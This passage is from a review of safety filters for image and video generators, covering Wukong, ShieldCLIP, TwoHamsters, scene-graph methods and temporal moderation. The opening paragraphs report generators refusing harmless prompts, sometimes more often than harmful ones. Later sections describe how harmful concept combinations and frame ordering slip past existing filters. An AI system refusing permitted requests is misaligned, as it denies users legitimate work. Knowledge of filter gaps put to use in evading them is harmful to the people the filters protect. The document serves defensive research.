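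Two systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than the harmful versions. DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. In one pair, the harmless prompt asked for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes and was refused, while the harmful one asked for smugglers planning such routes in a warehouse and was accepted. Both express the same concept, so a concept label could not have separated them. Calling the second prompt harmful is also debatable, since it could describe a scene from a crime film.

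Filtering the finished image does not prevent wrongful refusals either. According to Cheng and colleagues, FLUX1.1-Pro uses such a filter, yet it refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence. The judges considered only 6% of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from the same prompts harmful. The two models generate different images, but a gap this wide suggests that the FLUX filter blocks violent-looking images regardless of context.

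A service could rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT refused 3% of them instead of 74%. However, people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so the pictures would often not have been the ones users wanted. ConceptGuard's repairs could also change what a prompt means.

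Other studies have found that generators refuse prompts that weren't designed to look dangerous. In *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of how well generators depict different cultures, DALL-E 3 returned 33.5% of the requested images in the "people" category, compared with 97.6% for food. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned 98.8% of the images of people. *CuRe* attributes the missing images to safety filters.

More recent systems differ widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that describe a scene without stating a detail such as race or gender, for example "A person sprinting on a track field". GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests, and Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%. The failures were mostly in the race, religion and profession categories. Some may have had technical causes, but their concentration in these categories suggests that a filter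 was reacting to sensitive subjects.

Filters for chat models that accept images have similar trouble with wording. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested detectors on 218 harmless image-text pairs that contained dangerous-sounding expressions. Its own detector wrongly flagged 40 of them, and the others flagged between 97 and 178. On harmless pairs whose image and text matched only loosely, its detector did much better, flagging 8 of 218. Filters may therefore learn to accept unusual pairings more easily than alarming words.

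### Labelling each image: Wukong

GPT-4o-mini labels each Wukong image yes or no for each of seven categories. OpenAI's moderation model provides a second set of labels, and GPT-4o-mini re-evaluates the image when the two disagree. The researchers checked about 10% of the images by hand, mostly ones with conflicting labels, and report high agreement with the final labels.

The dataset also records the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that anyone with the same generator can reproduce the image. The seed can change the label. For a prompt describing a woman tracing her fingers along a man's "bare flesh", GPT-4o-mini labelled the image from seed 0 safe and the image from seed 1 sexual. It described both as pictures of hands, so the difference may partly reflect inconsistent labelling.

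A filter that reads only the prompt cannot predict a difference caused by the seed. Wukong therefore inspects the image while it is being generated, which is possible because the first denoising steps determine much of the content. In one demonstration, Stable Diffusion received a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for the rest, and the finished image still contained blood.

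The filter works in four stages:

1. The generator runs nine complete denoising steps and most of the tenth, out of about 50.
2. Wukong turns one word for each category, such as "violence", into a query. It compares these queries with every region of the unfinished image, using cross-attention weights that the generator has already learned.
3. For each category, it averages the features of the regions, giving more weight to those that match the category's word, and converts the result into a probability.
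4. If the highest probability exceeds 0.5, it stops the generator. Otherwise the generator finishes the image.

The calculation has the same form as Latent Guard's cross-attention, but the keys and values come from the unfinished image instead of the prompt's words. Reaching a decision takes about 1.9 seconds, while generating the whole image and then checking it takes more than ten.

The table shows how well several filters ranked unsafe images above safe ones, measured by AUC. One version of Wukong was trained only on safe/unsafe labels.

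| Test prompts | Latent Guard | OpenAI's moderation model, text only | Wukong, safe/unsafe labels | Wukong, category labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-Demons | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.893 | 0.955 |
| I2P | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.877 |
| CoPro | 0.744 | 0.838 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

The last two columns compare two versions of Wukong that use the same images and category words and differ only in their labels and final prediction layer. Latent Guard and ConceptGuard lack such a comparison. Recording the category raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06, which is good evidence that labels more detailed than safe/unsafe can improve training. The experiment does not show whether labelling specific concepts would help further.

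Wukong's lead over the text filters is less informative because the test counts a text filter as wrong if it flags a harmful prompt that happens to produce a safe image. A service might still want to block that prompt. The paper also claims accuracy comparable to image filters, but its tests did not include any.

Wukong works only with generators built on a U-Net, an older type of neural network, and many newer generators use transformers instead. Like Wukong, *InGuard* checks unfinished images, and it tests this on five newer open models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2. It measures both safety and how often the safeguards disturb harmless requests, which Wukong does not report separately.

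### Labelling the caption and the image separately: ShieldCLIP

Poppi and colleagues use separate labels to retrain CLIP as ShieldCLIP, which moves the embeddings of unsafe content towards those of safe content so that a generator given a violent prompt produces a peaceful image. Its predecessor, Safe-CLIP, does this to every generated caption and image. In the fraud example, it would also move the embedding of the harmless office image.

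ShieldCLIP's training depends on the labels. Let *T* be the text encoder in training and *T*₀ a frozen copy of the original. For a human-written caption *t* and its rewritten version *t*′, the basic penalty is

−cos(*T*(*t*′), *T*₀(*t*′)) if *t*′ is safe

−cos(*T*(*t*′), *T*₀(*t*)) if *t*′ is unsafe

A safe caption therefore stays where the original CLIP put it, while an unsafe one moves towards the caption from which the language model rewrote it. The image encoder follows the same rule, with the original photograph in place of the human-written caption. Contrastive penalties like CLIP's then keep captions and images matched, which gives four cases:

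| Rewritten caption | Generated image | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps both in place and matched to each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | Moves the caption towards the original caption and matches it to the generated image, which stays in place |
| Safe | Unsafe | Moves the image towards the original photograph and matches it to the rewritten caption, which stays in place |
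| Unsafe | Unsafe | Moves both towards their safe originals and keeps them matched to each other |

The contrastive penalties are essential. With only the cosine penalties, unsafe captions never retrieved harmful images, but unsafe images always retrieved harmful captions, and the quality of generated pictures fell sharply.

### Separating the labels from the data

ShieldCLIP differs from Safe-CLIP in both its method and its data, so Poppi and colleagues trained each method on both ViSU and ViSUv2. To train ShieldCLIP on the older ViSU data, they added separate labels. They also trained a version of ShieldCLIP on ViSUv2 with every generated item labelled unsafe. The table gives the percentage of harmful results. In the last two columns, the search query is an unsafe caption or image, and the result counts as harmful if the top match is harmful.

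| Method and training data | Images from I2P prompts | Images from ViSUv2 prompts | Caption retrieves image | Image retrieves caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 38.1 | 25.4 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Safe-CLIP, ViSU | 21.8 | 6.1 | 62.9 | 71.2 |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSU | 7.4 | 2.2 | 34.5 | 19.1 |
| Safe-CLIP, ViSUv2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 34.9 | 15.2 |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSUv2, everything labelled unsafe | 6.7 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 26.6 |
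| ShieldCLIP, ViSUv2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 20.8 |

On I2P, the new data and the new method helped about equally. Changing only the data reduced the share of harmful images from 21.8% to 8.1%, and changing only the method reduced it to 7.4%. Using both reduced it to 3.5%.

The version with everything labelled unsafe helps show how much the separate labels contribute. On the new data, ShieldCLIP's method reduced harmful images from 8.1% to 6.7% without separate labels and to 3.5% with them. The labels therefore account for more than two-thirds of ShieldCLIP's improvement over Safe-CLIP on I2P. They cannot work alone, because some of the penalties apply only to safe or mixed pairs. When Poppi and colleagues kept the labels but dropped the penalty for mixed pairs and applied the penalty for unsafe pairs to every pair, the share of harmful images rose to 8.1%.

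Safe-CLIP did better than ShieldCLIP in one test. After training on ViSUv2, it returned a harmful caption for 15.2% of ViSUv2's unsafe images, compared with 20.8% for ShieldCLIP. But on the older ViSU test data, its rate was 59.9%, compared with 22.6% for ShieldCLIP.

The detectors that measured harmful images in these experiments had also labelled ViSUv2's images, so the results could favour methods trained on those labels. Poppi and colleagues repeated their main comparison with LlavaGuard, which was not used in the labelling. On I2P, LlavaGuard classified 1.8% of the images as unsafe with ShieldCLIP and 11.5% with the original Safe-CLIP. The choice of detectors therefore does not fully explain ShieldCLIP's overall lead, but the runs that separate the effects of data and method were not checked with an independent detector.

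The evidence that ShieldCLIP protects harmless content is mixed. It recognised ordinary images better than Safe-CLIP but worse than the original CLIP, correctly classifying 79.5% of food photographs, compared with 74.8% and 88.1%. But pictures generated from everyday captions were slightly worse than with Safe-CLIP. Their FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, was 17.8 with ShieldCLIP, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and 14.7 without safety training. Few everyday captions mention a listed concept, so these tests do not measure how ShieldCLIP handles harmless content such as a surgeon with a scalpel or a cook with a knife.

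### Why the prompt still matters

A defender of prompt labels can reply that a request can be harmful even when the picture it produces is not. Suppose someone asks for a picture of a named colleague being murdered, and the generator draws the colleague at a bus stop. A label based on the output would be "safe", but the prompt may be evidence of a threat. The user can also try again, and if a prompt has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe image, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. A service that checks every image can still catch it, but a text filter would learn the wrong label from a dataset that marked the prompt safe after one attempt.

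Cheng and colleagues note that an image involving privacy or discrimination may look benign without its prompt, so they showed their judges both. For instance, a photorealistic picture of a man's front door is harmful if the prompt asked for the home of a particular witness in a trial. Commercial services have reasons to check both prompts and images, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes filters for each.

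Output-based labels can also become outdated when the generator changes, since a prompt labeled safe because an old model drew it badly may produce an unsafe image with a newer one. The ViSUv2 prompts produced unsafe images 25.4% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 33.4% with the newer SDXL. For violent prompts, the rate rose from 30.2% to 42.7%. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT Images 2.5 for "new risks that emerge as models become more capable".

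The rate does not always rise, however. On I2P, the same detectors flagged fewer images as unsafe for SDXL (33.6%) than for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (38.1%). LlavaGuard flagged more for SDXL (33.4%) than for the older model (24.8%), so the direction of change depends on the classifier. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a model without unsafe images, its rate of unsafe outputs on a fixed set of prompts fell from 33.5% after 25,000 training steps to 15.6% after 100,000.

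Developers can limit this problem by keeping the prompts and generating new images whenever they change the model. For a dataset the size of Wukong-Demons, that means generating and judging 76,400 images each time. Concept-level labels don't need updating, because a prompt about murder expresses that concept whichever model generates the image. If a dataset records both the concept in each prompt and the safety of the resulting images, a developer can find the prompts that express an unsafe concept but have so far produced only safe images, and test those first on a new model.

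## When harmless concepts are harmful together

A concept list works as a filter only if inputs that match nothing on it are usually safe. Zhang and colleagues built TwoHamsters, released in April 2026, to study cases where that assumption fails. The name refers to hamsters being solitary and fighting when housed together. One published example is a picture of a syringe and white powder. A syringe is ordinary medical equipment and white powder could be flour, but together they suggest drug use. ConceptRisk has no deliberate examples of this kind.

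### What counts as compositional harm

Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is safe according to platform policies and human judgement, and 0 if it is unsafe. Let *G* be the image generator. Two concepts *v*₁ and *v*₂ are compositionally harmful if

*F*(*v*₁) = 1, *F*(*v*₂) = 1 and *F*(*G*(*v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂)) = 0

where *v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂ is the combination of the two in one scene. The definition also works for three or more concepts, but TwoHamsters mainly uses pairs, which people can check more reliably. An image counts as a case only if it shows both concepts and is unsafe. A syringe on its own doesn't count, and neither does an unsafe image without the powder.

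A defender of concept lists can reply that "drug use" is itself a concept, so a developer could add it to the list. A filter that recognized the whole scene would then flag the picture, although neither object in it is listed. Harmful combinations of harmless things therefore get past a list of forbidden words or objects, but they get past a concept filter only if it fails to recognize what the combination means.

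CLIP often seems to miss the harm that arises when harmless concepts are combined. When Zhang and colleagues compared embeddings, the harmful images were close to the names of their harmless parts but not consistently close to text describing the harm. Latent Guard and ConceptGuard both start from CLIP, so they probably have the same problem, though their trained layers might recover some of the meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not test either system.

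The combination can also be harmless. Some antibiotics come as a white powder that a nurse dissolves and draws into a syringe. A rule that blocked every picture with both objects would block harmless pictures, just as a rule against every picture with a knife would.

### How the researchers built TwoHamsters

A language model proposed pairs while playing people of different occupations, faiths, races, ages and genders, because the researchers wanted to look beyond their own cultural knowledge. Experts kept 51 pairs in six categories:

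| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

Another language model wrote about 100,000 candidate prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, used the image model FLUX.1 to generate an image for each remaining prompt, and dropped prompts whose image did not match the requested concepts. Three experts then checked whether each remaining image showed the right concepts and was as safe or unsafe as intended. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73. The experts were the researchers themselves and knew which verdict each prompt was meant to produce, so outsiders might agree less.

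The finished dataset has about 20,000 prompts. Of these, 5,851 combine the two concepts of a pair in text and 11,702 contain a single concept. The rest are mostly harmless combinations and requests that start from pictures.

Some of the pairs are debatable. One includes cannabis leaves, which many policies restrict even without a second object. The societal harm category includes a meteor with the Earth and a sandstorm with a city, which would suit a film poster and a weather report. Many services would therefore allow some of the images that count as failures in the results below.

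### Why a weak model can look safe

Zhang and colleagues report two defence rates. Let *A* be the share of prompts for which the image shows both concepts, and *U* the share for which it shows both and is unsafe. Then

overall defence rate = 1 − *U*

conditional defence rate = 1 − *U*/*A*

A model gets credit under the overall rate whenever it avoids the harmful image, even if it failed to draw what the prompt requested. The conditional rate includes only images that show both concepts.

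FLUX.1 drew both concepts for 99.35% of the prompts, and 98.43% of all its images showed both and were unsafe. Its overall rate is 100 − 98.43 = 1.57%, and its conditional rate is 1 − 98.43/99.35 = 0.93%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both concepts for only 48.59% of the prompts, and 41.46% of all its images showed both and were unsafe. Its overall rate is 58.54%, but its conditional rate is 1 − 41.46/48.59 = 14.67%.

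| Model | Both concepts shown | Both shown and unsafe | Overall defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 41.46% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 71.55% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 90.55% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 98.43% | 1.57% | 0.93% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful image for about 585 of 1,000 prompts. In 514 of those cases (88%), the image was harmless because the model had failed to draw at least one of the concepts. A developer who replaced it with a model that draws the requested concepts more reliably would lose that protection.

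Methods that remove concepts from a generator can also seem more effective than they are. On ten of the pairs, KSCU, the method with the best overall rate, raised SDXL's overall rate from 22.75% to 44.62%. The conditional rate rose only from 6.22% to 13.13%, because much of the overall gain came from drawing the two concepts together less often. The modified model's success rate at drawing unrelated pairs also fell from 88.5% to 71.4%.

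FLUX.1's results are close to 100% partly because the researchers kept prompts for which FLUX.1 had drawn the right concepts and the experts had accepted the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was not used to select the prompts and still produced an unsafe combination 90.55% of the time, so the problem is not confined to FLUX.1. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users ask for such combinations.

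The automatic judge is another source of doubt. The researchers trained it on TwoHamsters, where images of a pair are unsafe and images of a single concept are safe, so it could have learned to call an image unsafe whenever both concepts appear. That would push every model's conditional rate towards zero. The judge's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters, but at only 0.49 on another dataset whose combinations it had not seen.

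The conditional rate can also be too harsh on a commercial service. It covers only images that show both concepts, so it leaves out refusals, even though refusing may be the right response. The overall rate counts refusals as successes. For text requests to GPT-image-2, the overall rate was 15.95% and the conditional rate 4.22%. When the researchers instead supplied two harmless pictures and asked the model to merge them, the rates were 33.20% and 22.76%. Because each picture was harmless on its own, checking uploads separately would not be enough.

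### How existing filters did

Zhang and colleagues also tested filters on FLUX.1 images of harmful combinations and on safe images, with about ten harmful images for every safe one. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy and precision figures.

| Filter | What it checks | Harmful combinations caught | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | 35% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.9% | 1% |
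| LlavaGuard | Image | 46.9% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 24.7% | 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.5% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | Image | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.1% | 35% |

The best single filter, NSFW-T, classifies prompts as safe or unsafe without naming a concept. This counts against simply preferring concept labels, because a prompt-level classifier can apparently detect a harmful meaning that no single word carries. However, the comparison included no filter that matches prompts against a concept list, so such a filter might have done better or worse.

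NSFW-T's result is also less impressive than its recall of 83% suggests, because it blocks many harmless prompts. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful combinations. At the measured rates, NSFW-T would block 83 of the harmful prompts and about 3,500 harmless ones, while Q16 would block 53 harmful prompts and about 120 harmless ones. These false positives are easy to miss in the test set, which has so few safe items that a filter that flagged everything would be right about 92% of the time.

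The prompts may also have helped NSFW-T, because the language model that wrote them was instructed to express the risk through an interaction between the two concepts, so the wording could contain clues beyond the objects themselves. A social network that receives only the finished image also can't use a prompt filter.

### Known pairs and new pairs

The image filters may have done badly only because they had never trained on such pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained two of them on half of TwoHamsters and tested them on the other half, splitting the data in two ways. One split was random, so different prompts for the same pair could appear in both halves, and the other kept half of the pairs out of training.

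| Filter | Recall before training | Recall on known pairs | Recall on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Both filters still caught far more on unseen pairs than before training, so they learned more than a list of bad combinations. But judging by MultiHeaded's F1 scores of 77.49 on known pairs and 57.65 on unseen ones, about a third of its alarms were false on known pairs and about half on unseen ones. Part of its improvement may come from flagging more images overall. Only about 25 pairs were held out, so the result also depends on which pairs were chosen.

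A developer can stop known abuses by listing harmful pairs of concepts, but the list can't cover abuses that nobody has thought of yet. A set of 1,000 individually harmless concepts allows 499,500 pairs. Most of these are harmless too, but new memes and events keep changing which ones are not.

Better-matched safe examples might help a filter learn what makes a combination harmful. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, gives each training image two questions. One is innocent alone but harmful with the image, and the other is harmless with the image. The model learns to refuse the first and answer the second, so it cannot succeed by refusing every question about that image. TwoHamsters mostly contrasts a pair of concepts with each concept alone. A closer equivalent to the two-question method would contrast the drug scene with a nurse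 preparing an antibiotic, since both pictures would contain a syringe and white powder.

### Labelling the relation between concepts

Another option is to label how the concepts relate. A scene graph records the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. A knife could appear in both "cook – cuts – onion" and "man – threatens – woman", but a filter that uses the relations could allow the first scene and block the second.

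*USD* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) generates a scene graph for a single image and classifies the graph's attributes and relations. It reports F1 scores 95.52% higher on average than those of earlier methods. This gain is relative, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.88 would be about that large. The method can also locate the harmful part of an image. It removed 95% of harmful content while preserving 76.34% of the image's consistency, so the labels can guide image edits as well as refusals.

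Relations can also guide a generator while it works. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, treat phrases in the prompt as the points of a graph and connect them more strongly when they affect nearby parts of the unfinished picture. A small network gives each connection a score between 0 and 1, and the generator suppresses the connections with high scores. The network trains on pairs of prompts that share most of their content but differ in the action. If *s*ᵤ is the score for the unsafe action and *s*ₛ the score for the safe one, part of the penalty is

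max(0, *m* − *s*ᵤ + *s*ₛ)

where *m* is the margin by which the unsafe score should exceed the safe one. With a margin of 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.1 incur no penalty, while scores of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.3. The network therefore gains nothing by giving every scene with a knife a high score.

On violent prompts from I2P, this method reduced the share of unsafe images from 65.5% to 34.8%. A version that built the graph from the text alone reduced it to 52.4%, and one with a fixed policy for relations reduced it to 57.6%. The method seems to need the image as well as the text to identify relations, because the same words can produce different scenes.

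The same experiment only partly supports using relations rather than concepts. EraseAnything, which removes concepts, did slightly better on those prompts, with 33.2% unsafe images. But it did worse on three other sets of violent prompts and changed related harmless images more, which is where a method based on relations should have the advantage.

Relation labels work best when the harm is an action, such as a threat or a punch. They help less with the syringe and the powder. "Syringe – next to – powder" describes the picture accurately, but the harm lies in what viewers associate with the two objects. The same is true of many of TwoHamsters' hate pairs, which depend on stereotypes or religious taboos. A filter needs cultural knowledge as well as a description of the scene to catch such pairs.

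Two projects try to add that knowledge. *TIDIER* (2026) argues that existing defences do not represent harm as a relation between two harmless concepts, and builds a knowledge graph that links harmful tropes to harmless alternatives, which serve as targets for repair. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to start from everyday objects and add associations step by step, including possible risks. This could uncover pairs that no expert had listed, but it could also go too far, since a few associations can connect almost any household object with a crime.

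### Harm spread across video frames

In a video, the parts of a harmful scene can appear at different times. *VSG-Safe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man with a knife, then the knife in the air, then a second person in a defensive posture. Each frame is ambiguous, and no frame shows both people, so a filter has to connect the frames to recognise a threat.

VSG-Safe does this in three steps:

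1. It finds the people and objects in each frame and gives each one an identity that lasts through the video.
2. It adds their attributes and predicts the relations between them, even for two people who never share a frame. The graph grows as new frames arrive.
3. One network reads the graph for attributes and another reads it for relations. A learned gate, similar to ConceptGuard's, decides how much each result counts.

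The verdict on a video with obvious nudity can thus rely mostly on attributes, and the verdict on an armed threat mostly on relations.

The researchers tested it on 340 videos, half of them safe. The table gives the average accuracy of four existing detectors, the accuracy of the best of the four (Qwen-VL, a general model), and the accuracy of VSG-Safe.

| Where the evidence appears | Average of four detectors | Qwen-VL | VSG-Safe |
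|---|---|---|---|
| In a single frame | 83.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Across neighbouring frames | 62.4% | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| Across separated frames | 57.5% | 68.8% | 95.0% |

When unrelated frames separated the evidence, the existing detectors did little better than guessing, which would score about 50%. VSG-Safe's accuracy fell by 35.91 percentage points when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues removed the relations from its graphs, and by 16.92 points when they removed the attributes. The difference is this large partly because they designed about two-thirds of the test videos to depend on relations.

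VSG-Safe also had the advantage of training on videos similar to the researchers' test videos. Its F1 score fell from 97.62% on those videos to 78.45% on UGVD, an older collection of short generated videos. The next-best detector scored 63.65% on UGVD.

A more direct test gave Qwen-VL the scene graph along with the video. On 42 videos, its accuracy rose from 42.88% to 95.24%. The researchers had picked videos on which such models did badly, and the new instructions also spelled out which actions were safe or unsafe, so the graph may not account for the whole gain. Still, this approach lets a developer add relations to an existing filter without replacing it.

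Mistakes in the graph can make a harmless video look harmful. VSG-Safe sometimes mistook a remote control for a gun pointed at a person. Its data cover only 27 types of relation, so the developer still has to maintain a list. A list of relations can generalise further than a list of pairs, because a relation such as "threatens" can apply to a knife, a gun or a broken bottle. In a larger test of 3,007 videos with unfamiliar objects, attributes or relations, VSG-Safe's accuracy was 94.61%, compared with 96.77% on familiar ones. However, the unfamiliar elements often resembled familiar ones, as a slap resembles a punch.

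### When the order of events matters

In T2VSafetyBench's temporal-risk prompts, the harm lies in the sequence. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove that a filter which ignores the order of frames cannot detect such harm reliably. Suppose the filter gives each frame a risk score *s* and judges a video by its highest score:

*b* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

A filter that takes the maximum of the frame scores ignores the order of the frames. Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, have a maximum of 0.3 in any order. If shuffling the frames of a harmful video makes it harmless, the filter still blocks both versions or allows both. Averaging the scores has the same weakness, and so does checking frames one at a time against a list of concepts.

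The order of a video's frames affects whether people would block it. Cao and colleagues showed 110 participants videos that a frame-by-frame filter had allowed but a model that processes frames in order had classified as harmful. Participants would have blocked 70.6% of the videos in their original order and 16.0% of the shuffled versions. Shuffling could have hidden the harm by making the videos confusing, but participants would have blocked only 12.9% when the videos played backwards, which kept the motion smooth. The videos were chosen to expose the filter's weakness, so these percentages don't describe generated video in general.

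A scene graph does not necessarily record the order of events. VSG-Safe's graph lists objects, attributes and relations but has no separate entry for when each relation holds, so "Man – holds – gun" could describe someone picking up a weapon or putting it down. A dataset could record the order explicitly, possibly without labelling every frame. Participants who saw only eight still pictures from each video, in order, would have blocked 59.8% of the videos, so a few labelled moments may capture most of the harm.
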